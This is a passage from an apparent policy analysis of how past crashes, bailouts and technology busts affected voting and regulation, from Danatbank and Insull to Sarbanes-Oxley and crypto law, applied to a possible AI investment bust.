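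National security concerns might make a government unwilling to sell a failed AI developer. If officials thought a model could help attackers break into power grids, they would worry about who bought it out of bankruptcy. Britain's Conservative government nationalized the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971, largely because the armed forces depended on its engines. The cost of developing a new jet engine had ruined the company, and the state kept it until 1987. Rolls-Royce may be a better guide than the bank rescues to what would happen to a frontier developer with military customers.

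State ownership alone would not make AI models safer. A passive shareholder has no say over which models a company tests or releases, and an active one that wants its money back has a reason to push for earlier releases. The state would also be regulating a company it owns. Any improvement in safety would have to come from the terms of the purchase, which a government has the most power to set when the company runs out of money.

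### The Intel stake

Governments can buy stakes in technology companies without a crash. In August 2025, when there was no financial crisis, the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, the American chip maker, for $8.9 billion. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before but was not about to go bankrupt. Most of the money came from grants Intel was already due to receive under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes domestic chip factories. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was close to $25.

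The stake is passive. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. That clause gives Intel a financial reason to avoid the outcome the government most wants to prevent, without any official having to manage the company.

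The government could seek a similar clause from an AI developer, triggered if the developer released a model that had failed an agreed safety test. It could also ask for a veto with hardly any ownership, as it did when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. The government received a "golden share" that lets it block some plant closures and a move of the headquarters abroad. Neither deal concerns safety, but they show that an American administration can negotiate this kind of control.

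The US government's stake in Intel also complicates the forecast. Before 2025, a US government stake in a large technology company would have looked like strong evidence of an emergency. Now it could just as well be ordinary industrial policy. By late 2026, politicians were proposing both government stakes in AI companies and bans on bailing them out. A later section covers these proposals.

### The political cost of the 2008 rescues

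Voters hated the bank bailouts, and legislators knew it before they voted. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) by 228 votes to 205. Nate Silver of the website FiveThirtyEight found that only 8 of the 38 members facing competitive races that November had voted yes. The rest of the House split almost evenly, with 197 for and 198 against. Members in close races may have differed in other ways, such as by representing more moderate districts, but the gap is large and fear of the voters is the obvious explanation.

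American share prices fell by almost 9 percent that day. The House passed an amended version on October 3, by 263 to 171, after the Senate had added popular items such as tax breaks and higher deposit insurance. Adding them was another use of Rodrik's packaging tactic, and fear about the market also helped the bill pass.

Some lawmakers suffered politically for supporting the bailout, known as TARP. Robert Bennett, a conservative Republican senator from Utah, lost his party's nomination in May 2010 at a convention where delegates chanted "TARP". The bailout's effect on general elections is harder to measure because many Democrats who had backed it also backed the health care reform of 2010. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan, Eric McGhee and colleagues found that supporters of that reform lost a significant share of the vote. Some of the blame for the bailout also fell on the wrong president.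 In a Pew survey of July 2010, 47 percent of Americans thought that Obama had signed TARP into law, and only 34 percent knew that George W. Bush had.

Voters came to see the rescue of the car industry more favorably, though it was unpopular at first. A bill to pay for it failed in the Senate in December 2008, so the Bush administration used TARP money instead. By the 2012 election, about six in ten voters in Ohio, where many people make cars and parts, approved of it in exit polls. Voters there could see whose jobs the money had saved. An AI developer employs a few thousand well-paid people in a handful of cities, and many other workers may see it as a threat to their own jobs. Voters would therefore probably see its rescue as much more like AIG's than GM's.

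The anger also led Congress to bar the Federal Reserve, in the Dodd-Frank Act, from designing an emergency loan for a single failing company, as it had done for AIG. The Fed's emergency lending programs must now be open to a broad group of firms and need the Treasury's approval. Regulators can still act quickly for banks, as they did in March 2023 when they guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, most of whose customers were technology companies and their investors. But a direct rescue of one AI developer would need either new legislation, which few members of Congress would want to vote for, or money that Congress had already approved for something else.

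The second route seems more likely, given how the Bush administration paid for the car rescue and the Trump administration paid for its stake in Intel. Officials could act quickly and put safety conditions in the contract without waiting for a divided Congress. But those conditions would bind only the company that signed, and a later administration could agree to drop them without asking Congress.

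## Studies of regions and people hit by losses

Countries that had financial crises differ from other countries in many ways, so comparing averages across countries cannot show for certain that a crisis changed how people voted. Researchers can get stronger evidence by comparing towns or people within one country that were similar before a shock but differed in how exposed they were to it. These towns or people had the same government, choice of parties and national news. If their voting followed the same trend before the shock and diverged afterwards, the shock is the likely cause.

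The method measures only the gap between more and less exposed places, so it misses any anger that spread evenly across the country. Each result also comes from one country at one time, and most of these studies measure votes, which affect laws only indirectly.

### Hungary's Swiss franc loans

By September 2008, about two thirds of Hungarian household debt was in foreign currencies, nearly all of it in Swiss francs. The forint then lost 23 percent of its value against the franc before the April 2010 election, which raised household debt by 4 percent of annual GDP. Far-right parties, chiefly Jobbik, went from 2.2 percent of the vote in 2006 to 16.7 percent in 2010.

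Whether a family had a franc loan depended mostly on when it had borrowed. The government subsidized forint mortgages from 2000 but cut the subsidy back in 2004, and foreign banks then offered franc loans at lower interest rates. Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, used this difference to compare 3,475 zip codes:

far-right vote share = β × (foreign-currency share of loans × POST) + zip code effect + county-by-year effect + controls

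POST equals 1 after 2008 and 0 before. The two effects remove lasting local differences and county-wide changes. The controls include income, education and total household debt, because franc loans were more common in poorer and less educated areas.

The estimate of β is 4.4, which means an area with only foreign-currency loans would have had a far-right vote 4.4 percentage points higher than an area with none. The average foreign-currency share was 63 percent, which implies an effect of about 2.8 points, or a fifth of the far right's 14-point gain. More and less exposed areas had voted similarly before 2008, and the gap that opened in 2010 was still there in 2018.

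Jobbik's 2010 manifesto mentioned foreign-currency debt seven times and promised to halt evictions for a year and refinance these borrowers' loans in forints. The manifesto of Fidesz, the largest opposition party, did not mention the subject. In parliament, Jobbik's members blamed international banks, the International Monetary Fund and the established parties, according to SAFE (2022), a finance research institute in Frankfurt.

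The far-right vote rose more where more people defaulted on foreign-currency loans. It barely responded to defaults on forint loans, which were associated with gains for the center-right opposition instead. Jobbik, the far-right party, had promised forint borrowers much less. Verner told MIT News that Jobbik had won over middle-class people with mortgages who probably would not have voted for the far right otherwise. The loss does not seem to have made them more hostile to foreigners in general, since areas more exposed to foreign-currency loans were no more likely to take the anti-migrant side in a 2016 referendum.

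Fidesz adopted Jobbik's policy, though Jobbik never joined the government. In September 2011, weeks after Jobbik began a petition on the subject, the Fidesz government let borrowers repay their loans at a favorable exchange rate, and the banks bore most of the cost. In 2014 it made banks pay borrowers compensation worth more than 3 percent of national output and converted the remaining housing loans into forints.

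If an AI investment bust left households paying for power lines built for empty data centers, a small party could win votes by promising to make technology companies pay instead, and the government might copy the promise. Hungary's borrowers supported a party that promised to relieve their losses, which is a different aim from preventing the next crisis.

### Two failed banks in Germany

In Hungary, Jobbik blamed the banks that had actually made the loans. The German banking crisis of 1931 shows how a party can use a crisis to blame a scapegoat it had already chosen.

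Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, failed in July 1931 after a textile company that owed it a huge sum went bankrupt. Dresdner Bank, about the same size, failed in the same crisis. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) compares 209 cities using records of bank branches and of the banks that companies used. A city counts as exposed if it had a Danatbank branch or if Danatbank's clients held an above-average share of the city's company assets.

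Average city incomes fell by 14.4 percent between 1928 and 1934, and by another 7.8 percentage points in cities exposed to Danatbank. The Nazi vote share rose by 17.2 points on average between September 1930 and July 1932, and by 2.9 points more in exposed cities than in similar ones. Danatbank's presence had not predicted Nazi support in any earlier election, including the 1930 election, when the Depression had already begun.

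Cities that depended on Dresdner Bank lost about as much income as those that depended on Danatbank, but the Nazi vote did not surge there in the same way. The press had mostly identified the crisis with Danatbank and its Jewish head, Jakob Goldschmidt. Newspapers mentioned Goldschmidt around 50 times more often during and after the crisis than before, while mentions of Dresdner Bank's leaders hardly changed. Nazi papers used Goldschmidt as proof of their claim that Jewish financiers were ruining Germany. Doerr and colleagues found no evidence that Danatbank had lent more carelessly than the other large banks.

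The effect was also much larger in cities with a history of anti-Semitism.

| Cities compared | Extra rise in the Nazi vote where Danatbank was present |
|---|---|
| All cities | 2.9 points |
| No votes for anti-Semitic parties before 1914 | 1.9 points |
| Some votes for anti-Semitic parties before 1914 | 6.0 points |
| No earlier pogrom | 1.8 points |
| An earlier pogrom | 6.1 points |

Dresdner Bank's presence had no such pattern. Income losses also explain little of the difference in votes. When Doerr and colleagues removed the part of the effect that ran through lower incomes, at least nine tenths of it remained. Danatbank's prominence as the center of the crisis, whoever ran it, could explain part of the contrast between the banks, but prominence alone would not explain why its failure mattered three times as much in places where people had voted for anti-Semites a generation earlier.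 The most convincing reading is that people who had lost money turned to the Nazis partly because the party's story about who was to blame already made sense to them.

Exposure to Danatbank explains only a small part of Hitler's rise. Slightly under half of the cities were exposed, so the extra 2.9 points there account for about 1.3 of the 17.2 points gained in the average city. The crisis probably had a larger effect than this, because people in unexposed cities also read about Goldschmidt, and a comparison between cities leaves out the effect on their votes.

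An AI crash could produce a similar mismatch between cause and blame. Several developers might have overspent equally, but the public might direct most of its anger at the one with the best-known chief executive or with foreign owners. The resulting law could then target that company or country and leave the rest of the industry unchanged. Germany's experience also suggests looking at whom people distrusted before the shock. Voters who already resented China, immigrants or rich technologists would have a familiar explanation, whereas inadequate model testing would be a new idea to most of them.

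Economic distress sometimes helps the far left rather than the far right. Doerr and colleagues cite work by Braggion, Manconi and Zhu, who found that a shock to bank lending in China between the wars led to more strikes with Communist support. In Germany, unemployed people tended to back the Communists, while better-off voters moved to the Nazis after 1930.

### British welfare cuts

A government's response to a crisis can also cause losses. Britain's Conservative-led government, which took office in 2010, cut spending to reduce the deficit left by the financial crisis. Local welfare spending per person fell by 23.4 percent in real terms in five years. The cuts affected people who received particular benefits, so the expected loss per working-age adult varied by district, from £177 a year in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town.

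In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) compared support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted to leave the European Union, across these districts before and after 2010. In a district with average losses, the cuts added about 6.5 percentage points to UKIP's vote share in local elections, 3.5 in European elections and 3.8 in national ones. UKIP had not done especially well in economically weak areas before 2010, even though the financial crisis had begun two years earlier.

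Fetzer also followed individuals through a survey of about 40,000 households. People who lost a benefit, for example because officials decided their public housing had a spare bedroom, became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials did not care about them. The district results are therefore unlikely to come only from changes of mind among people who had not lost benefits.

Leave won the 2016 referendum on EU membership by 3.8 points. Fetzer estimates that its vote would have been at least 6 points lower without the cuts, enough for Remain to win. This estimate is rougher than the well-founded ones for UKIP, because it assumes that anything that raised UKIP's vote also raised the Leave vote in the proportion usually seen across districts.

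Some voters did blame the government that had made the cuts, since support for the Conservatives fell among those affected. The Leave campaign blamed the EU instead, telling voters that hospitals were closing because of EU immigration policies and that money sent to the EU could pay for health care. Fetzer thinks this message probably worked best where the cuts had been deepest. The study does not test that directly, so it is weaker evidence about blame than the comparison of the two German banks.

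After an AI bust, tax revenue would fall and some governments would want to cut spending. Britain's experience suggests that cutting benefits at that point could do as much political damage as the bust itself, and that voters could direct their anger at something unrelated to either. The reform people vote for under pressure may have little to do with the original problem, even if relief weakens the pressure for reform, as Drazen and Grilli argued.

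### Robots and the vote

Automation creates winners and losers in the same places. When a car plant installs robots, the engineers may earn more while the welders lose their jobs, and an average for the town would hide both changes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore measured each person's exposure to robot adoption in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015.

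They could not simply use each person's current job. A welder who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe from robots. Instead they estimated which jobs a person would probably have held in the labor market as it was before automation:

exposure = sum over occupations of (chance of holding the job × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in that country and year

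People more exposed to robot adoption were more likely to support radical-right parties. The result holds when Anelli and colleagues account for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), also linked exposure to robot adoption with lower satisfaction with government and democracy. It predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries, to rule out domestic factors that might have driven both adoption and votes.

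The parties that gained seldom campaigned against robots. Anelli and colleagues describe them as favoring tighter borders, opposing ethnic diversity and being impatient with representative democracy. Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from automation vote much like people who lose from globalization. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspected that the decline of labor unions helps explain why the reaction came from the right, but the team was still collecting data to test this.

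The United States followed a similar pattern in 2016. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the change in the Republican presidential vote from 2012 to 2016 between areas where exposure to robots had grown quickly and areas where it had not. Donald Trump gained more where exposure had grown faster, even when they compared areas within the same state and accounted for trade and offshoring. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had stopped growing in the years just before the election.

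Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect would have been enough to change the result. The study compares places, not individual voters, so it cannot show that displaced workers themselves changed their votes. The European study is better evidence on that point.

Frey and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans favored policies that would restrict machines to dangerous jobs. But Trump had campaigned mainly on trade and immigration, and his 2018 tariffs matched that campaign. Limits on automation had the support of a large majority but did not become law, perhaps because no major candidate had made them a central promise.

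Workers have sometimes blamed the machines themselves. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machinery in 1811–13, when the gains from mechanization mostly went to factory owners. Frey and colleagues report that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14 percent. Although the Luddites blamed the right cause, their protests did not lead to rules on how employers could use the machines. Most of these workers could not vote, and in 1812 Parliament made destroying certain machines punishable by death.

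Generative AI could affect how people vote differently from industrial robots, for two reasons. People can see it and talk to it, so they may find it easier to blame. It also threatens office workers and recent graduates, who are less likely than factory workers to support the radical right. They might turn to a party, left or right, that promised to protect office jobs, much as middle-class borrowers in Hungary turned to Jobbik.

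Researchers could adapt these designs by comparing people according to how much of their work AI can do. This would be harder than with robots, because the people most exposed to AI are often graduates in large cities, whose politics are also changing for other reasons. Data centers are hard to study because companies choose sites with cheap power and friendly officials, so the places that get them may have different politics to begin with. A good test would resemble the comparison of the two German banks, with two groups of towns that lost the same number of jobs but heard different explanations for the loss.

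### How long a job loss changes people's views

People vote for many reasons, so votes are a poor guide to which policies they want after a loss. In *Explaining social policy preferences* (2013), Margalit repeatedly surveyed the same national sample of Americans about their jobs and politics over four years, starting before the financial crisis. This made it possible to observe how people's views changed when they lost work.

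People who lost a job became more supportive of welfare spending, and the views of left- and right-leaning voters moved closer together. But the change disappeared soon after they found new work. Meanwhile, support for welfare spending among the public as a whole fell during the first four years of the slump.

Barnes and Troeger (2015) offer an explanation for these opposite movements. People who feel insecure want more protection for themselves, but a weak economy also makes people worry about the government's deficit, which reduces their support for taxing and spending. Data from a British panel and surveys in 32 countries supported both parts of this explanation. Responses also differ by country. In Sachweh's comparison of three countries, demand for more public welfare was associated with losing one's own job in Britain and with acquaintances losing theirs in Sweden, with no clear pattern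 in Germany.

These opinions faded quickly, which seems to conflict with the evidence from Hungary, where the effect on votes lasted at least eight years. One difference is that the Hungarian borrowers' trouble continued, since the forint lost another 30 percent against the franc between the 2010 and 2014 elections. Gyöngyösi and Verner also suggest that people come to like a party more once they have voted for it. A loss can therefore have a lasting effect on party loyalty even if it affects opinion on a policy only briefly.

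If the same holds for AI, laid-off workers who soon found other jobs would probably stop pressing for new rules before an agency had finished writing them. Their demand could last much longer if automation closed off whole occupations. However, these panels measured attitudes to welfare rather than technology, and support for limits on AI may change differently, especially if people fear that their next job is also at risk.

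### Margalit's objection

Yotam Margalit later argued in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that researchers overstate the economic causes of populism. Margalit accepts that economic losses can decide an election, but argues that they explain only a modest share of the populist vote. Concern about immigration, a central issue for many populist parties, depends very little on whether people think immigrants affect their own finances. Some people may also be unhappy about the economy because they dislike social change, rather than the other way around.

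The studies in this section mostly support the claim about the size of the effect. Foreign-currency debt accounts for about a fifth of the Hungarian far right's gain, and Danatbank's failure accounts for a much smaller share of the Nazi surge. The objection that causation runs the other way applies less to these studies than to surveys that ask people how insecure they feel, at least where researchers measured exposure from loan records or bank branches that predated the crisis. For example, dislike of social change in 1932 could not have determined where a bank had opened branches by 1929.

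The British referendum and the American election of 2016 were both close enough for a modest shift to decide them. Almost any influence worth a point or two was decisive, so calling automation or austerity the cause of either result overstates its role. Most of the winner's supporters would have voted the same way without the shock, and they expect the policies that first attracted them. A shock blamed on AI could therefore put a new government in power without giving it any particular wish to regulate AI.

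## What earlier technology busts left in law

Several past busts began, as an AI bust would, with speculation in a new technology. The laws that followed mostly regulated how companies raised money, kept accounts or set prices, rather than the technology itself. A law regulates a technology if it governs how people build or operate it, as a rule about train brakes does and required tests for frontier AI would. It regulates financing if it governs how companies borrow, sell shares, own one another or report their profits, as a limit on borrowing to build data centers would.

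Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, a 1997 survey of three centuries of English and American history, shows that most major new rules on trading shares and bonds came right after crashes. Traders were among the first to use the telegraph and the telephone, but neither invention led to a burst of regulation. Banner argues that the public has always distrusted speculators, but limits on trading lack support during a boom because too many people are making money. Many of them change their minds when prices fall, though Banner notes that some sharp falls led to no new regulation.

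### Britain's Railway Mania

The British Railway Mania of the 1840s is close to being such a case. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calls it by many measures the greatest technology mania in history. Relative to the size of the economy, railway companies spent the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States today. Odlyzko reports that almost all of it came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. In 1847 about twice as many men were building railways as were serving in the British Army.

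Railway share prices doubled between 1843 and 1845, as the history website Railway Mania recounts, because investors expected a recent rise in profits to continue. Buyers could pay for new shares in installments, putting down perhaps a tenth of the price and owing the rest as construction went on, so the bills kept arriving for years after the shares had fallen. There was a banking panic in 1847, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value.

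The public blamed George Hudson, a member of Parliament whose companies controlled more than a quarter of the railway network. In 1849 shareholders discovered that Hudson had paid dividends out of capital and profited from deals with his own companies, and he had to resign. Hudson's abuses were real, but Odlyzko calls him a convenient scapegoat who let investors avoid thinking about their own mistakes. Investors could have worked out from reliable figures that demand would be too low for all the new lines.

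Parliament did little in response. In 1849 a House of Lords committee recommended independent audits of railway accounts, but Parliament did not pass a law requiring them. An 1850 act made it easier for companies to abandon lines they had permission to build. In 1851 Parliament abolished the separate railway commission it had created five years earlier and returned its duties to the Board of Trade. Railways did not have to publish accounts in a standard form until 1868, after another panic.

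Several things probably reduced the pressure for a law. Parliament had approved each line by a separate act, and many members had invested in railways or served as directors, so a serious inquiry would have embarrassed them. Shareholders had already removed the best-known culprit. The investors who lost money may not have attracted much sympathy. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) disputes the usual story that they were mostly inexperienced amateurs. People also still wanted trains, and although investors avoided ordinary railway shares for years, they kept buying railway bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything.

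### The American panic of 1873

American railroads had built mostly with borrowed money, so their bust spread further. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt, and a depression lasted until 1879.

The best-known railroad laws of the decade were about freight rates. Midwestern farmers often had only one railroad to ship with, and many paid more to send grain a short distance than merchants in big cities paid to send it much farther. Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, named after a farmers' organization called the Grange. These laws limited what railroads could charge, and some created state commissions to enforce the limits.

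The panic doesn't explain the Granger laws well, because the first ones came before it. Illinois and Minnesota passed their first laws in 1871, and Illinois strengthened its own in the spring of 1873, months before Cooke failed. Iowa and Wisconsin acted in 1874. The depression may have made farmers angrier about rates, but the complaint and the proposed remedy were older. The hard times also helped the railroads, which argued that rate limits were scaring off investors. Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had all dropped their strict limits by 1878.

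Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887, more than 13 years after the panic of 1873. The immediate cause was a Supreme Court decision four months earlier, which barred states from regulating railroad rates on journeys that crossed state lines. The act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts and created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal agency of its kind. The commission was weak at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to set rates, and Congress did not grant that power until 1906.

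These laws regulated what shippers cared about, prices and access, but not the trains themselves or the bonds that had ruined investors. After an AI bust, a similar law might limit what a dominant AI company could charge its business customers, or stop it from favoring its own products, without making its models any safer.

### Samuel Insull and the electric utilities

The collapse of Samuel Insull's electricity companies in 1931 and 1932 led to much more legislation. Insull had built one of the largest groups of utilities in the United States, and its failure wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, according to Cudahy and Henderson's *From Insull to Enron* (2005). Time's *Power Death of an Era* put the losses at $750 million, more than 1 percent of American output in 1932, and most of the losers were small investors. Other groups failed too. The SEC Historical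 Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* counts 53 utility holding companies, with $1.7 billion of securities outstanding, that went into receivership or bankruptcy after the 1929 crash.

The electricity business itself was fairly healthy. During the Depression, manufacturers' revenues fell by 63 percent, while those of electric utilities fell by only 6 percent. Insull's problem was a pyramid of holding companies, which mainly own shares in other companies. Each layer borrowed to buy control of the one below.

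In an invented example of how this multiplies losses, a local utility has $100 million of assets, funded half by bonds and half by shares. A holding company buys half the utility's shares for $25 million, borrowing half the price. A second holding company buys half of the first one's shares for $6.25 million, also borrowing half the price.

| Company | Assets | Debt | Value of its shares | Value of its shares if the utility's assets lose 10 percent |
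|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local utility | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $40 million (down 20 percent) |
| First holding company | $25 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million (down 40 percent) |
| Second holding company | $6.25 million | $3.125 million | $3.125 million | $0.625 million (down 80 percent) |

Insull's two top companies stood above six layers of other companies and owned large blocks of each other's shares. In 1930 he bought out a rival investor for $56 million, using loans secured on the top companies' shares. He also borrowed to keep building through the slump, as he had promised President Hoover he would. When share prices fell sharply in late 1931, the lenders took control.

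Politicians had disliked Insull for years. In 1926 he gave $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, the head of the Illinois commission that regulated his companies. The Senate refused to seat Smith, and in 1928 it ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the whole industry. The inquiry took seven years and filled 84 volumes. It had little effect until the collapse, which hurt the small shareholders who had been Insull's most loyal supporters. Franklin Roosevelt attacked the "Insull monstrosity" in his 1932 presidential campaign.

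Insull was in Greece by then, and the press treated him as a fugitive. Turkey eventually sent him back, but juries acquitted him in two trials and a judge dismissed the charges in a third. Before any verdict, the House of Representatives debated the Securities Act of 1933 for five hours and passed it unanimously, with members repeatedly citing Insull as a reason for it. The act made companies disclose the risks of the shares and bonds they sold. A second law in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce these rules and oversee stock exchanges.

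The Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935 targeted companies like Insull's much more directly. The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* describes its purpose as ensuring that financial structures like his could never exist again. Its "death sentence" clause required the SEC to break up pyramids and limit each holding company to a single connected system. The industry spent millions fighting the bill and nearly defeated it. Then a Senate committee found that a utility executive had paid for a thousand fake telegrams in the names of residents of a small Pennsylvania town, and Roosevelt got the votes he needed.

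Roosevelt's government also expanded public power, meaning electricity that public bodies produce or sell. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power. Senator George Norris, another of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, had promoted public operation of a federal dam on the Tennessee River since the 1920s, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover had vetoed his bills. The government mostly built new power systems instead of nationalizing Insull's, so this public ownership did not require a bailout.

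The utility law lasted unusually long. The number of holding companies registered under it fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958, so enforcement was strong, contrary to what Coffee's theory would predict. Cudahy and Henderson report that the system stayed largely intact until the 1990s. Congress repealed the act in 2005. The act may have worked partly because it required the SEC to change the structure of the industry, and the pyramids would have been difficult to restore once they were gone. A duty to test each new AI model would be easier to undermine, because regulators would have to enforce it again with every release.

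### The dot-com bust and Sarbanes-Oxley

The dot-com bust destroyed much more wealth than the Insull collapse, but it did not lead to a comparable attempt to restructure the industry. American shares lost $8.3 trillion, and seven in ten 401(k) retirement accounts lost at least a fifth of their value, according to Ramzanali. About 4,800 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003. Telecom companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, much as AI companies may now be building too many data centers.

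For two years, Congress passed no major law in response to the falling market. Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden debt in off-balance-sheet entities, went bankrupt in December 2001. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill in April 2002, while a stronger Senate bill faced resistance. On June 25, the telecom company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. Three weeks later, the Senate passed its bill 97 to 0, and the final version, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, became law on July 30.

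This timing is some of the best evidence that blame matters separately from the size of a loss. Most of the fall in share prices had already happened when Congress acted, but in the final weeks before it did, a second huge fraud made Enron look less like an exception. Politicians could blame auditors as well as a few executives, because Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. The approaching midterm elections may also have hurried lawmakers.

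Sarbanes-Oxley addressed the problems that the frauds had exposed. Besides the rules on audit committees and internal controls described earlier, it created a public board to inspect auditors and required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. It did not regulate what an internet company could offer the public.

Regulation of the internet itself stayed light, and some of it became lighter. Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, remained in force. In November 2001 Congress extended a ban on new taxes on internet access. In March 2002 the Federal Communications Commission decided that cable internet was not a telecommunications service, which kept it free of many of the rules for telephone companies. Most people who had lost money on internet shares still liked using the internet, so they had little reason to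 want it restricted.

If AI models turn out to be useful but unprofitable, an AI bust could have the same result, with new rules on how AI companies report revenue and none on what their models can do. But AI differs in that it can threaten the jobs of people who have never owned a share in an AI company. Those people would object to the technology itself, although they might want limits on replacing workers more than they want safety tests.

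Cudahy and Henderson expected officials to water down or ignore the post-Enron laws in the next boom, as they had done with New Deal laws in the 1990s, because, they argued, nobody wants to stop a boom. Congress did weaken Sarbanes-Oxley in 2012, when the JOBS Act excused many newly listed companies from an outside audit of their internal controls for up to five years. But the economy was recovering slowly at the time, and Congress loosened the rules to revive it. Most of Sarbanes-Oxley remains in force.

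### Crypto from crackdown to friendly rules

Cryptocurrency regulation went from a crackdown to a friendlier regime in under three years. The total value of cryptocurrencies fell from about $3 trillion in November 2021 to less than $1 trillion a year later. In May 2022 TerraUSD collapsed. It was a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, but it did not have enough safe assets behind it. That November FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing.

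A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud within a year, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. Regulators meanwhile used existing laws against the rest of the industry. In June 2023 the SEC sued the two best-known exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, for trading unregistered securities. In November Binance pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Congress passed no crypto law in this period, so the crackdown depended in large part on who was running the agencies.

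The harm then faded as bitcoin rose from about $16,000 after the FTX bankruptcy to over $100,000 in December 2024. FTX's administrators also recovered enough to promise most customers the full dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, plus interest. Customers who had held bitcoin still missed its recovery, but few had lost everything. Banner's explanation applies here in reverse, since people who are making money again have less reason to support restrictions.

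Crypto companies also began spending heavily on elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the industry spent $130 million in 2024. The largest of these groups, Fairshake, took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and prominent crypto critic who chaired the banking committee. That claim is doubtful because Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than 4. But other members of Congress could not rule out that the money had mattered, and most did not want to risk being targeted in their own races.

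Trump took office in January 2025 after promising to fire the head of the SEC. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February and its case against Binance in May. On July 18, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. FTX had gone bankrupt 32 months earlier. The Senate had passed the act 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor.

The GENIUS Act allows companies to issue stablecoins if they hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for each dollar of coins. They must publish the contents of these reserves monthly, and coin holders get priority if the issuer fails. These rules respond to the kind of failure that destroyed TerraUSD. The act does much less about what happened at FTX, because it does not set general rules for how exchanges protect their customers' money.

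The GENIUS Act created federal duties that stablecoin issuers had not had before, so it was not purely deregulatory. The industry wanted the law because it gave stablecoins a secure legal status. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it a "light-touch approach" (quoted in CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The dropped enforcement cases are a clearer example of a deregulatory backlash.

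The industry has had less success since then. It wanted a second law, the Clarity Act, to set rules for the wider crypto market. On September 15, 2026, a motion to advance the bill failed in the Senate, receiving 49 votes to 50 when it needed 60. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. White (2026), in *Issue 110*, gives several reasons. Trump had disclosed $1.4 billion in crypto profits, which made Democrats insist on stricter ethics rules. Two Republicans from farm states feared that rewards paid on stablecoins would draw deposits away from the local banks that lend to farmers. Coinbase had also delayed the bill by months when it withdrew its support in January.

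White, a strong critic of the industry, argues that it wanted a statute because a later president can reverse what regulators have done. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission are now writing rules friendly to the industry, but these are easier to undo than an act of Congress, as the crackdown was. If a government responded to an AI crash only through agency decisions, its successor could cancel them within months.

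The November 2026 midterms were a further setback for crypto groups, which spent more than $170 million. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that most of it went to competitive races where their candidates lost. They spent $64 million in Ohio, where Brown won back a Senate seat. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that this record means little, because the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

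White thinks the crypto industry's influence came largely from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that this fear should now be weaker. With Democrats about to control both houses, crypto companies may spend the next two years defending the rules they already have, according to PYMNTS's *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Crypto, Banks and Stablecoin Regulation* (2026). The GENIUS Act has not been repealed. AI companies have copied crypto's political spending strategy, and the two industries' super PACs together spent about $250 million on the 2026 elections.

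### Does the law follow the blame?

| Bust | Loss | Who took most of the blame | Main laws and delay | What they regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
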